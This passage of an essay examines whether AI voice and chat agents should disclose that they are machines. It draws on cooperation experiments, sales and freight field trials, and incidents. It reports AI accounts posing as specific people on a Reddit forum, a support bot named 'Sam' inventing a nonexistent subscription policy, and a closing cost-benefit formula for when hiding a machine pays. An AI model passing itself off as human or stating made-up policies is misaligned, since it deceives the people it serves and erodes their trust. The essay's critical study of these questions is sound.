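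Late disclosure cannot give back the choice, and how much that matters depends on what the person can still undo. If the system identifies itself at the end of a booking call and asks whether the restaurant still wants to hold the table, the manager can say no and has lost only a minute. A customer who bought insurance from a voice she took for a person's may have a few days to cancel. Someone who told his secrets to a machine he believed was a human friend can't take them back, and learning the truth may be the most painful part.

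Telling people the truth afterwards may not be enough to make deception acceptable. Researchers often do this with volunteers they have deceived, but those volunteers have also agreed to take part in a study, and in the case of Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, review boards at the Masdar Institute and MIT oversaw the experiment. A waiter who answers the phone during dinner has not agreed to take part in a study, and no review board oversees the call.

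Disclosure after the call would also erode the advantage that the delay was meant to protect. A restaurant that learns that a recent caller was a machine will listen more carefully to later callers. After a few such messages, the staff will know that some callers are machines, and the deployer will keep only the advantage that remains when listeners are unsure. Hiding would work for longer with people who receive only one such call in their lives. For an ordinary booking, there seems to be little reason to wait until the end of the call, because the announcement takes the same few seconds as at the beginning and the receptionist has by then already done the work.

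## Do people cooperate less with a machine that says what it is?

The argument for hiding a machine depends on the factual claim that people hold back from a machine something they would give to a person. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues tested this claim with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They found that a bot passing for human won more cooperation than real people did, but lost this advantage when players knew it was a bot. They called this the *transparency–efficiency tradeoff*.

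### True and false labels

The researchers recruited 698 people in the United States and Canada through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. They ran five sessions between December 2, 2017 and January 13, 2018, four months before Google demonstrated Duplex. Each person played at least 50 rounds with one partner, either another participant or a bot. The researchers correctly told about half of the players whether their partner was a person or a bot, and told the rest the opposite.

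| | Players told "human" | Players told "bot" |
|---|---|---|
| **Partner was a person** | 170 | 180 |
| **Partner was a bot** | 160 | 188 |

The false labels let the researchers hold the kind of partner fixed and change only what the player believed about it.

After the game, the researchers asked the players what they had heard about their partner. Ten answered incorrectly, so the researchers excluded them and their partners from the analysis. The other players evidently remembered the label, but some may not have believed it, and any who suspected a trick would have made the label's measured effect smaller.

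### How the bot chose its moves

The bot ran an algorithm called S++. In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) had compared it with 24 other algorithms across a wide range of two-player games. It was the only one that did well on all six of their measures at every game length, from 100 to 50,000 rounds. It also settled into a way of playing within relatively few rounds, whereas many learning algorithms need thousands, which is more than human volunteers will play.

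S++ has a set of ready-made strategies, which its designers call experts, and repeatedly chooses which one to follow. In Crandall and colleagues' studies with people, it had thirteen. Five were trigger strategies, which aim at some pattern of play, such as steady cooperation, and punish a partner who departs from it. Five others aimed at such patterns but did not punish departures. One expert secured the best result it could guarantee whatever the partner did, which in the prisoner's dilemma means always defecting. Another learned from the partner's behaviour.

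The choice among them depends on a number called the aspiration level, which is the average payoff per round that the program currently treats as achievable. The procedure runs like this:

1. The program sets the aspiration level. In the 2019 experiment it began at 3, the payoff that each player gets when both cooperate.
2. It calculates the highest average payoff that each expert could bring and sets aside every expert that falls short of the aspiration level.
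3. It picks one of the remaining experts. If the current one is already bringing in enough, the program stays with it, and otherwise it starts trying others.
4. It follows the chosen expert for a number of rounds, *m*, and records its average payoff over those rounds, *R*.
5. It moves the aspiration level towards *R* and returns to step 2.

Crandall and colleagues give the rule for the last step as

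new aspiration = λ^*m* × old aspiration + (1 − λ^*m*) × *R*,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how slowly the program revises its standard. Suppose, to take an invented value, that λ^*m* is 0.9, and that a player defects so often that the bot averages only 1 point a round. The aspiration level drops from 3 to 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. After another stretch like that it drops to 2.62. An expert that could never bring more than 2.7 points, which the program excluded at the start, is now back in the running, and the program will settle for payoffs that would earlier have sent it looking for something better. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues note that S++ becomes less likely to work towards mutual cooperation as its aspiration level falls.

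When the program played with people, its aspiration level sank on average over the 50 rounds, and it sank further when the players knew they faced a bot. In 50 simulated games between two copies of the program, the level stayed much higher.

Every player who met a bot met the same algorithm, but its moves depended on how that player behaved. If a label makes people defect a little more, the bot's aspiration level falls and it becomes less likely to seek cooperation, which gives people a reason to defect. By round 40, the gap between labelled and disguised bots may therefore partly reflect the bot's response to those defections. This might not matter to a deployer, who would lose the cooperation either way, but the opening rounds are the first place to look for how much people mind the label itself.

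### What the label changed

The label made no significant difference in round 1. In rounds 2 and 3, players cooperated significantly less with a supposed bot, whatever their partner had done so far. In the researchers' regression for round 2, the coefficient for a supposed human partner was 0.47. On the usual logistic scale, the odds of cooperating were therefore about 1.6 times as high as with a supposed bot. The partner's cooperation in round 1 had a coefficient about twice as large, at 0.98.

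The figures are too imprecise to show that people started without prejudice and acquired it within a single round. The estimate for round 1 was 0.13 with a standard error of 0.15, so the true effect could have been zero or as large as the 0.40 that the researchers found in round 3.

Over the whole game, players cooperated in 46 percent of rounds with bots and 41 percent with people, counting both labels together. S++ held cooperation roughly constant, while cooperation between people decayed, as it commonly does in repeated games. The cost of the bot label was about ten percentage points, or five rounds in fifty. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues show the four groups as curves and don't give an average for each, but if the label cost ten points with either kind of partner, the overall averages imply roughly these rates:

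| Partner | Players told "human" | Players told "bot" |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 46% | 36% |
| A bot | 51% | 41% |

The tradeoff is that a disguised bot did better than a person whom players knew to be human (51 against 46), while a bot that disclosed what it was did worse (41). People whom players took for machines did worst of all.

The researchers analysed all 50 rounds and found no sign that the penalty for being labelled a bot changed as the game went on, even though players had seen plenty of the bot's behaviour by the later rounds. Cooperation with disclosed bots did eventually match cooperation with known humans, but only because cooperation between people had fallen.

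As a possible remedy, the researchers truthfully told another 190 players that their partner was a bot, and added that, according to data, players did better by treating it like a human partner. These players behaved much like those who had heard only that it was a bot. The advice may have been too vague to help, since people did not treat one another especially well in this game. Players also had to trust a claim about data that was not explained to them. The result shows only that this one sentence of encouragement failed, and other messages from a deployer might still work.

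### From a silent game to a telephone call

S++ has little in common with Duplex, although Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues present their work as a response to it. S++ cannot converse, and players saw only choices and points, so they could judge their partner only by its label and moves. Crandall and colleagues had already found that S++ and people reached mutual cooperation in fewer than 30 percent of rounds across four games, and that people did not manage it consistently with each other either, so the disguised bot's advantage was over a rather weak human baseline.

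The players were online workers from two countries, and the researchers tested only one kind of disclosure, telling players that their partner was a bot. They suggested that later studies might describe a bot's ability to learn or its tendency to cooperate. They measured cooperation in a dilemma but not other benefits, such as speed or customer satisfaction. Their example of a comparable situation is a help desk, where a customer who distrusts the bot waits for a human even though the bot could have solved the problem sooner. They thought disclosure could help in other settings. For instance, people may find it easier to criticise a product to a machine because nobody's feelings would be hurt.

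The experiment's age also matters, because it took place about five years before ChatGPT, when few people had held a sensible conversation with a computer. A player who learned in December 2017 that she was facing a bot probably pictured something cruder than she would today. It is hard to guess whether that would make her more or less cooperative, since a crude machine might seem both less reliable and less worth exploiting.

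### When ChatGPT decides for someone else

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), a team led from the University of Konstanz, asked the same question about a language model in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*. They recruited 3,552 people online, of whom 2,905 played five games and 647 judged whether a person or a machine had made particular decisions. The machine, an early version of ChatGPT from January 2023, took over the decisions of one of two human players, who kept the winnings. This makes the study closer to a booking call than the 2019 experiment was, because a receptionist who is uncooperative with Duplex also deprives a person of a table.

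One of the five games was the prisoner's dilemma, played once. In the *stag hunt*, both players do best if both cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone does worst. In the *trust game*, the first player may send 2 units of money, which the experimenters triple, and the second decides how many of the 6 to return. In the *coordination game*, two players who cannot communicate try to pick the same planet from a list of five. In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to divide 10 units, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything.

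| Decision | Towards a person | Towards ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: players who cooperate | 56% | 49% |
| Stag hunt: players who cooperate | 76% | 70% |
| Trust game: first players who send money | 74% | 62% |
| Trust game: units that second players return, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Coordination game: players who pick the most popular planet | 69% | 60% |
| Ultimatum game: average offer, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |
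| Ultimatum game: lowest offer that players accept | 4.12 | 4.17 |

Every difference goes against the machine, and all are statistically significant, though the last is tiny. Players treated ChatGPT worse even though it cooperated every time in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. In both games, its involvement raised the players' expected earnings on average, despite the penalty. But nobody saw the outcome of any game before playing the next, so the players couldn't discover how generous it was.

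Nearly half of the players had used ChatGPT before, but their experience didn't significantly reduce the loss either. The researchers also let some players personalise the model by answering seven questions about themselves, such as whether they preferred fairness or efficiency. Everyone in those groups was told that ChatGPT would decide according to the other person's answers, but players treated the personalised model no better than the unpersonalised one.

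One feature of the design may have enlarged the differences. Whenever the players could know who was deciding, the researchers asked them for two choices, one in case it was the person and one in case it was ChatGPT. Someone who answers the same question twice in a row may feel that the answers ought to differ, whereas a receptionist handling a single call isn't prompted to make that comparison.

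### Partners who might be either

Dvorak and colleagues also included groups that made a single choice without knowing whether a person or ChatGPT would decide for the other side. Their partners could secretly delegate the decision to ChatGPT, and did so 41 percent of the time. The players expected this, rating the likelihood that others would delegate at 2.86 on a scale from 0 to 4.

They nevertheless behaved as if they were dealing with a person. On the researchers' overall index, which combines all the decisions according to their effect on earnings, players scored 0.71 with an unknown partner. In the groups where the other player could delegate openly, they scored 0.71 towards a person and 0.63 towards ChatGPT. If players had weighed the odds, they would have scored about 0.68 with an unknown partner (0.59 × 0.71 + 0.41 × 0.63), so they seem to have given the partner the benefit of the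 doubt.

This is the best evidence so far for telling every business that a caller may be a person or a machine. The Konstanz players did not become more cautious with everyone, as a restaurant that weighed the odds would, so the machines gained and the people lost nothing.

However, I would not expect a restaurant to remain so generous after a year of such calls. The players made each decision once, heard no voice and never found out whom they had dealt with, whereas a receptionist gets clues during every call and remembers the callers who failed to turn up. The 647 judges were better at identifying ChatGPT when they had more clues. When they saw only the decisions, they beat chance only in the prisoner's dilemma, where ChatGPT's constant cooperation gave it away. When they also read the short justifications, they beat chance in every game except the coordination game, because ChatGPT's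 reasons were more technical than people's.

People also delegated more of their decisions to the machine when the other player would not know (41 percent) than when she would (38 percent). The difference is small, but it suggests that some of them expected the penalty and wanted to avoid it.

### How large is the penalty?

Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses*, pooled 146 studies that compared how people treat human and machine partners. They chose studies in which both partners performed equally well, so that worse treatment of the machine would not simply reflect worse work. They measured each difference with Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of individual responses. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. A negative value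 means the machine got less than the human.

| Response | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Prosocial behaviour, such as giving money away | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 |
| Moral engagement, including guilt | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 |
| Strategic choices in economic games | −0.09 | −0.18 to 0.01 |
| Trust, measured by what people do | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 |

People were clearly less kind to machines than to other people. For example, they gave machines less in the dictator game, in which one player decides how much to give and the other has no say. But in games where each player has to consider the other's choice, the average difference was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

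The pooled result in the third row casts doubt on the machine penalty as a general law of human behaviour, but it is compatible with an average penalty of several percentage points. By a standard conversion, a fall in cooperation from 50 to 40 percent, about the size of the effect in 2019, corresponds to a *g* of −0.22. The fall from 56 to 49 percent in Konstanz corresponds to −0.16, which is inside the interval. The pooled result also suggests that the 2019 figure was rather high. The category combines choices from quite different games, so averaging could hide a penalty in one of them.

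The review is also already dated, because its literature search took place in February 2024, before the Konstanz experiment appeared. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025) explained in an earlier version, *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, that none of the generative AI studies they found met their criteria. In most of the studies they included, people met their partner only once.

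Other recent results are mixed. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (2024), players cooperated 52 percent of the time with people and 49 percent with AI, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) studied groups whose members saw only anonymous totals as feedback, and found that the group's behaviour predicted whether people cooperated but the label on a partner did not. That makes sense if the penalty depends on people being able to direct it at a particular machine. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) calls the machine penalty a recurrent finding, but its review of the wider literature concludes that AI does not consistently weaken or strengthen cooperation.

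People often cooperate less with a machine that says what it is. In the experiments that report a rate, the drop is between three and ten percentage points, but there are enough exceptions that a deployer could not safely assume the same drop among its own callers.

### Less trust or less guilt?

People might cooperate less with a machine because they think it will defect, or have no idea what it will do, and want to protect themselves. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues cite earlier work in which people believed that other humans were more cooperative and more intelligent than artificial partners. Alternatively, people might take advantage of a machine they expect to cooperate, because they don't feel bad about doing so. The same paper cites a finding from the 1990s that people break promises to a computer more easily than promises to a person.

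A simple calculation shows how the two causes interact. In the Konstanz version of the prisoner's dilemma, both players get 5 if they cooperate and 3 if they defect, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 8 while the cooperator gets 1. Let *q* be the probability, in the player's mind, that her partner will cooperate, and suppose that exploiting a cooperative partner feels as bad to her as losing *G* units. Cooperating is then worth 5*q* + 1(1 − *q*) to her, and defecting is worth (8 − *G*)*q* + 3(1 − *q*). She does better by cooperating when

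*G* ≥ 1 + 2/*q*.

If her guilt is worth 4 units, she cooperates if she thinks her partner is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. If she thinks the chance is only one half, she defects. This is the first cause, and good evidence that the machine cooperates would remove it. But if her guilt towards a machine is worth only 2.5 units, she defects even when she is certain that it will cooperate. Evidence that it cooperates won't help then, and may even do harm, because the money she gains by defecting rises from 2 units against a sure defector to 3 against a sure cooperator.

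Researchers can tell the causes apart by asking players to predict their partner's move. According to *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), Karpus and colleagues did this in 2021 with games that people played once, without communicating. The players expected an AI to be as cooperative as a human, yet they cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it. *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* found a similar pattern behind its small overall difference in cooperation. Among players who defected, those facing an AI were more likely to have predicted that their partner would cooperate, so more of them were exploiting their partner rather than protecting themselves. Yasseri and colleagues also cite a 2016 paper by de Melo and colleagues, *People Do Not Feel Guilty About Exploiting Machines*.

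The Konstanz results suggest that guilt explains only part of the effect, because some of the games give players nothing to feel guilty about. In the stag hunt, a player whose partner cooperates gets 8 for cooperating and only 5 for defecting, so the sensible reason to defect is doubt about the partner. Players defected more against ChatGPT. In the coordination game, players have no conflict of interest and only need to guess what the other will pick, and they did worse at this with ChatGPT too. The second player in the trust game faces no risk, because she decides what to return after the first player has trusted her, but she still returned less when the first player was ChatGPT. Afterwards, players rated the AI as less trustworthy and cooperative than people (2.08 against 2.25 on a scale from 0 to 4) and reported less concern for equality when it decided for somebody (2.99 against 3.26).

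Both causes therefore seem to contribute. Karpus and colleagues' players may have expected more of an AI than the Konstanz players did because the games or the descriptions of the machine differed. What people expect of an AI presumably depends on what they have read about AI lately.

People in the 2019 experiment had an obvious reason to feel less guilt about exploiting a bot, since taking its points hurt nobody. Feeling less guilt is harder to excuse in the Konstanz experiment, where a real person got less money whenever somebody exploited ChatGPT. The players knew this and still behaved less fairly. Perhaps they lose sight of a person who hands a decision to a machine, or perhaps they feel that she deserves less consideration for doing so. The second explanation fits the data poorly, because players were not significantly less generous when the other person had chosen to delegate than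 when ChatGPT had taken over at random.

A related explanation is that people may feel less gratitude towards a machine. When a person cooperates, her partner may feel obliged to return the favour because she could have done otherwise. Zhou and colleagues found that people credit machines with much less capacity for intentional action (*g* = −0.71) and less responsibility for outcomes (−0.51). A player who thinks the bot is just running its program may see nothing to repay. Yasseri and colleagues argue more generally that people can respond to what a partner does without feeling that they owe it anything. That would explain how players in the 2019 experiment could react strongly to the bot's moves yet keep penalising it for 50 rounds.

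These explanations call for different remedies. Dvorak and colleagues recommend pairing disclosure with measures that raise public trust, such as rigorous independent testing. Tests could correct low expectations, but someone who exploits a machine because she already expects it to cooperate would learn nothing new from them. Incentives look more promising for her. Yasseri and colleagues report a 2025 experiment by Makovi and colleagues in which rewards and punishments reduced the bias against partners whom people assumed to be machines. Restaurants already use such incentives when they charge customers who don't turn up, and the charge works equally well whether or not those customers would have felt guilty.

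## What does disclosure cost a business, and what does being found out cost it?

A business can lose a sale when a customer hangs up on its bot. *Frontiers* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known measurement of that loss, from a field experiment on sales calls to more than 6,200 customers. According to *Dynamic Voice Clones Elicit Consumer Trust* (Schanke, Burtch and Ray, 2022), the callers represented a lender in China and asked existing customers whether they wanted to renew a loan.

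### A loan offer by telephone

The researchers divided the customers at random into six groups. Proficient salespeople phoned one group, inexperienced ones phoned another, and a voice chatbot phoned the other four, which differed in when, if ever, customers learned that the caller was a machine. The publisher's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (INFORMS, 2019), lists the four timings as never, at the beginning of the conversation, after it, and after the customer had bought something. The calls were highly structured, so customers heard much the same offer whoever phoned.

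The bot that never identified itself sold loans by phone as well as the proficient staff did, and four times as well as the inexperienced staff. When it identified itself before the conversation, its purchase rate fell by 79.7 percent, to about four-fifths of the inexperienced staff's rate.

Customers who knew a bot was calling were curt, and their calls were much shorter. The loss remained when Luo and colleagues allowed for hang-ups and unanswered calls. They concluded that customers thought the disclosed bot less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The researchers attributed this to customers' subjective perception of machines, because the same software had matched skilled staff when customers didn't know it was a bot.

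That explanation is plausible, but the researchers randomised the announcement, not the customers' opinions of the bot, so people may have refused for reasons unrelated to how much they thought it knew. A lender that has a machine phone its customers is probably phoning thousands of them, which makes the offer look less like one chosen for the individual customer. Some customers may also have thought the call was a scam.

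The loss was smaller when the bot identified itself later, and also among customers who had used AI before. The finding about experience is more encouraging than the one from Konstanz, where experience with ChatGPT made no significant difference. The finding about timing needs some care, because disclosure after a purchase cannot prevent that purchase. It can only make the customer cancel or be warier next time, and the purchase rate does not measure either effect.

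### Truck drivers who hear "that, uh"

A later experiment, reported in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026), found a much smaller loss. The chatbot of YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that finds loads for truck drivers, phoned 11,000 drivers. It introduced itself as the dispatcher, asked whether the driver still ran a certain route, and offered a load. It left the price for a person to discuss later.

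In one version, the bot began by saying that it was an AI customer service agent. Other versions did not disclose this but added interjections such as "well" and "super", fillers such as "that, uh", or both. The last version used both and disclosed that it was an AI. In their online appendix, Xu and colleagues compare each version with a plain bot that did not disclose. The figures below are differences in percentage points.

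| Version of the bot | Drivers who responded | Drivers inclined to take the load |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure only | −11.1 | +0.8 (not significant) |
| Interjections | +5.6 | +10.1 |
| Fillers | +7.3 | +19.7 |
| Interjections and fillers | +7.3 | +13.3 |
| Interjections, fillers and disclosure | +1.8 (not significant) | +15.0 |

Disclosure on its own lowered the response rate from roughly 85 to 74 percent. But it did not detectably change the share of drivers inclined to take the load, which is what the platform ultimately wants. Perhaps most of the drivers who hung up after the bot said it was a machine would have turned the load down anyway.

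*Making voice chatbots more effective by design* (2023), from UNC Kenan-Flagler, the business school where Xu works, says that the human touches helped about equally with or without disclosure. This is right about the loads but too generous about the responses. Among bots with both kinds of human touch, disclosure still lowered responses by 5.5 points (7.3 minus 1.8). The sounds cut the loss from disclosure by about half and raised the disclosed bot to the level of a plain bot that did not disclose.

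YunYou then adopted the human-sounding speech. Among 572 drivers the bot phoned both before and after the change, responses rose by about 7 points and willingness to take a load by about 12. There was no comparison group, so a busier season or better loads could explain some of the increase.

Several differences may explain why disclosure badly hurt the loan calls but hardly affected the freight calls. The freight calls offered drivers a chance to earn money, while the loan calls offered customers money they would have to pay back. The drivers had also signed up to a platform that offers them work, and they knew that nothing would be settled until they had discussed the price. Finally, the loan experiment counted completed purchases, while the freight experiment counted expressions of interest, which people can give to a machine without giving anything up.

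### Pizza and electricity

Experiments with customer-service text chatbots examine the circumstances more closely, though most use invented companies. In *The impact of providing non-human identity cues about sales agents*, De Cicco, Elmashhara and colleagues (2025) had people order a pizza from a working chatbot for a fictitious food delivery service. In the first study, the bot's greeting included "I am a chatbot" for half of the 160 participants. Their trust in the company averaged 4.81 on a seven-point scale, against 5.26 for the others. They also thought less well of the company, but said they were about as likely to buy from it (5.06 against 5.17, a difference that could easily be chance).

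In the second study, with 231 people, the researchers compared a formal version of the bot with one that used emojis, animated pictures and the customer's name.

| Trust in the company, from 1 to 7 | No disclosure | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Formal chatbot | 5.35 | 4.23 |
| Warm chatbot | 5.03 | 5.23 |

Disclosure lowered the formal bot's score by more than a point. The warm bot scored slightly higher with disclosure, but the difference wasn't significant. This matches the freight experiment, where human touches offset some of the damage from disclosure.

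The third study seems to contradict Luo and colleagues' finding that early notice did the most harm in the loan calls. Some of its 214 participants read a page before the chat saying that they were about to interact with a chatbot, and they trusted the company as much as those who were told nothing (5.25 against 5.26). Others learned it from the bot during the chat, and they trusted the company less (3.82).

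What the participants already believed may help explain the difference. They were clicking through a menu of pizzas in a messaging window, and few of them can have imagined a person at the other end. The announcement was news to loan customers, but it told people ordering pizza something obvious. The bot also repeated it clumsily, with lines such as "I am a programmed textbot" and a thank-you for ordering with "the chatbot Pizzabot". The notice before the chat was worded differently and came only once, so the study cannot separate the effect of timing from the effect of repeated reminders.

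De Cicco and colleagues explain the drop in trust by *speciesism*, the belief that humans are superior to other beings, a concept they extend from animals to machines. Only participants who scored high on it lost trust. But their questionnaire includes statements such as "I prefer interacting with humans rather than non-human agents", so it partly measures dislike of chatbots, and people who dislike chatbots could be expected to lose trust when reminded that they are talking to one. The finding is still useful to a deployer, because it shows that the average combines customers who mind a great deal with others who don't mind at all.

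The effect of disclosure may also depend on what is at stake for the customer. In *Trust me, I'm a bot*, Mozafari, Weiger and Hammerschmidt (2021) asked people to imagine that they were moving house and had to transfer their electricity contract. They read a chat in which a service agent called Leon solved the problem, and half of them then learned that Leon was a chatbot. When the matter was routine, disclosure had no effect on trust (6.33 out of 7 without it and 6.26 with it). When failure would have put the customer on a much more expensive tariff, trust fell from 6.56 to 6.10, which is still high. The difference between the two situations was only marginally significant, so it is only a reasonable guess that the stakes matter. Most readers had also suspected Leon from the start. Those who were not told that he was a chatbot rated him at 3.02 on a scale from 1 (a chatbot) to 7 (a person).

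In a second experiment, with 197 people, Leon sometimes failed to solve the problem. Disclosure then increased trust, from 3.55 when participants weren't told that Leon was a bot to 4.06 when they were. They thought it no more competent, but rated its integrity and goodwill higher. This may be because people can blame a chatbot's failure on its limits, when they might have suspected a person of laziness or indifference. Deployers who hide a machine to look better should therefore consider how often it fails.

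### When customers start the conversation

*Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2026) combines 943 effect sizes from 327 studies of how customers respond to robots, chatbots and algorithms compared with human staff. Customers tended to think and feel less favourably about the automated agents, but their behaviour, such as choosing the agent or buying from the company, was the same as with a person. That is good news for deployers, but it doesn't answer the question in the loan experiment. The meta-analysis compares machines with people, while a deployer who already has a machine wants to compare it with the same machine in disguise. Still, if customers buy as readily from a machine as from a person, a business has less to gain from disguising it.

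Recent sales figures support this. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a trial on 100 commercial websites in which a chat assistant introduced itself by saying "I'm an AI shopping assistant". Twenty of the sites also had human chat staff. Among visitors who wrote at least one message, 11.26 percent of those who chatted with the AI went on to buy, book or leave their details, compared with 11.20 percent of those who chatted with a person. A conversation with the AI cost 1.8 percent as much as one with a person.

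Tannenbaum works for the company that sells the assistant. Every version of the assistant disclosed that it was an AI, so the trial did not measure how much revenue an undisclosed one would have brought in. Visitors who dislike chatbots can also close the window without writing anything, and neither percentage includes them. The comparison with having no assistant does count every visitor, and it found that the AI raised revenue per visitor by 10 percent. So an AI that discloses what it is can be worth having, even if some customers avoid it.

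The penalty for disclosure was large when a machine phoned people who had not asked for a call and wanted them to take on a debt. It was small or absent when people had opened the chat themselves, had little to lose, or stood to earn something. Gelbrich and colleagues cite research suggesting that disclosure can even help, since someone buying an antifungal cream may prefer a seller that cannot form an opinion of her. The studies differ in country, year, product and measure, so I would not put much weight on any single factor. But a restaurant that takes a booking call is more like the truck driver than the loan customer, because the unexpected caller is bringing it business. A company that uses such a caller should expect to lose some calls at the start, but few bookings in the calls that continue.

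### Late announcements and honest fillers

Since the timing of disclosure matters so much in a sales call, a deployer might move the announcement to the end. Luo and colleagues assigned their groups at random, so the groups were alike apart from what they heard. If more people buy when they learn late that the caller is a machine, some of those buyers must be people who would have refused had they known at the start.

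If a customer learns after the conversation, but before she signs, that she was talking to a bot, she can still refuse, so whether the delay was fair to her depends on why she goes ahead. She may go ahead because the call showed her that the bot was competent, in which case the delay let her judge it on evidence. Or she may go ahead because she has already spent ten minutes on the call and half agreed. Purchase rates don't distinguish between these reasons, but cancellations would help, because a customer convinced by the evidence has little reason to change her mind the next morning.

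If a deployer believes that customers only need a chance to see how good the bot is, the deployer can give them that chance openly. The bot could say that it is a machine, then answer a question about the customer's existing loan before offering her a new one. None of these experiments tested this approach.

Human-sounding speech is easier to defend after an announcement. If the listener knows that she is talking to a machine, a filler such as "uh" no longer supports a false belief, and UNC Kenan-Flagler calls the practice "honest mimicry". But this defence depends on the listener having understood the announcement, and YunYou's was easy to miss. In the sample transcripts from Xu and colleagues, the bot calls itself *zhineng kefu* ("intelligent customer service"), then says in its next turn that it is the dispatcher. A driver watching the road could well have thought that a person had come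 on the line, and an "uh" would have confirmed it. If human-sounding speech works partly by making people forget or doubt the announcement, some of the recovered responses result from concealment. Asking a sample of drivers afterwards whom they had been talking to would settle the question.

Another worry is that people may trust a machine for bad reasons even when they know it is one. Drivers told the human-sounding bot more about themselves, which the researchers took as a sign of greater trust. But an "uh" is no evidence that the load exists or that the price will be fair, so any trust it creates is unrelated to whether the bot deserves it. Schanke and colleagues found a more extreme case in an experiment in which people decided whether to trust an automated partner with money. Disclosure by itself made no difference to their trust. They were most willing to trust a partner that disclosed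 what it was and then spoke in a clone of their own voice, made from a recording of them reading a consent statement. These participants had been told that their partner was a machine, but they trusted it more because it sounded like them, which is not a good reason to trust it.

The freight results suggest that a sensible rule would allow fillers but not interjections. Fillers give the listener a moment to follow, as Duplex's did, while interjections such as "Super!" express a delight that nobody feels. Drivers who heard only fillers were more inclined to take the load, by about 6 percentage points, than those who heard both. A deployer could apparently leave out the interjections and lose nothing, although the researchers tested fillers alone only on a bot that did not disclose that it was a machine.

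### What exposure adds

All the losses described so far come from comparing a machine that discloses what it is with one that people never discover is a machine. In practice people do find out, and the business then has to explain both why it used a machine and why it didn't say so.

The most extensive evidence concerns people who use AI in their own work. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports thirteen experiments, with more than 5,000 participants, on supervisors, professors, analysts, designers, investment funds and others who either did or did not admit to using AI. Those who admitted it were trusted less every time. According to the university's report, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), students trusted a professor 16 percent less when they learned that AI had helped with the grading, investors trusted a firm 18 percent less when its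 advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20 percent less. Participants lost trust even when the person said that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had checked it.

Trust fell further when a third party revealed that someone had used AI, for instance after running the work through a detector, than when the person admitted it. So users fared best if they kept quiet and were not found out, worse if they admitted it, and worst if they were exposed.

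These experiments tested people who disclosed using AI, but they are often miscited as evidence about chatbots that identify themselves. A professor who admits to grading with AI has passed on a job that her students expected her to do, while a chatbot that says "I am an AI" is still doing its own job. Schilke and Reimann draw the same distinction in a passage that Glessmer (2025) quotes on her blog. They write that the person who discloses AI involvement is trusted "even less than an autonomous AI agent performing the same task", because it is unclear who is doing the work. In a follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, they trace the loss of trust to a sense that the person's conduct is unusual, less committed and less authentic, which are not natural complaints about a machine.

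They could be natural complaints about the person behind the machine. A customer who has Gemini phone a restaurant has also passed on a job, if a small one, and the restaurant may think her less committed to turning up. A company that has a bot answer its customers may seem to care less about them. Disclosing is probably still better than being found out, since the reason is the same in both cases. Someone who finds out from a third party learns that a machine was involved and also that she was not supposed to know. This is only probable because nobody in these thirteen experiments discovered that a conversation partner was a machine.

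### Two secrets that came out

One case of undisclosed AI use came to light in April 2025, when the moderators of r/changemyview announced that University of Zurich researchers had been running an experiment there for months. People use the Reddit forum to invite others to argue against their opinions. The researchers had used AI-controlled accounts to post more than a thousand comments without disclosing that they were AI, which the forum's rules forbade. Some accounts had posed as particular kinds of people, including a rape survivor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

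According to the researchers, no user said they suspected that the comments came from an AI. The researchers then told the moderators, as the study plan required. The moderators complained to the university and then told the members. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced legal demands. The university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher, and the team dropped its plan to publish. The forum's members had learned about the AI from a third party, which was the most damaging way to find out in Schilke and Reimann's experiments. A low chance that any one listener will recognize the machine gives its operators little protection if they will eventually have to tell someone.

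In the same month, users of Cursor, a program for writing software with AI, found that it logged them out when they switched between computers. One wrote to customer support and received a reply signed "Sam", which said that a subscription now covered only one device. Cursor had no such policy. Sam was an AI system that had made it up. By the time a co-founder, Michael Truell, said so in public, several customers had announced that they were cancelling. Truell apologised, and the company began to label the AI's emails.

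Nobody can say how many of those customers left because of the false policy and how many because of Sam, though most of them probably cared more about the policy. But the human name made the mistake more expensive. A customer who thinks an employee is telling her about a surprising new rule takes it as the company's word, and has less reason to check it before she cancels than if she knew it came from a bot. Errors also often expose a disguise, so a company may well have to explain both at once, and it loses the allowance that customers in the electricity experiment made when a bot they knew was a bot failed.

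These two cases show how a disguise can be exposed and that exposure can harm a business. They don't show how often this happens, because both cases made the news and a disguise that nobody discovers never does.

### When hiding stops paying

A deployer who cares only about money can put the two costs together. Let *G* be what it gains in a year by hiding the machine, *L* what it loses if the secret comes out, and *q* the chance that this happens within the year. Hiding pays as long as *G* is greater than *q* × *L*, which means as long as

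*q* < *G*/*L*.

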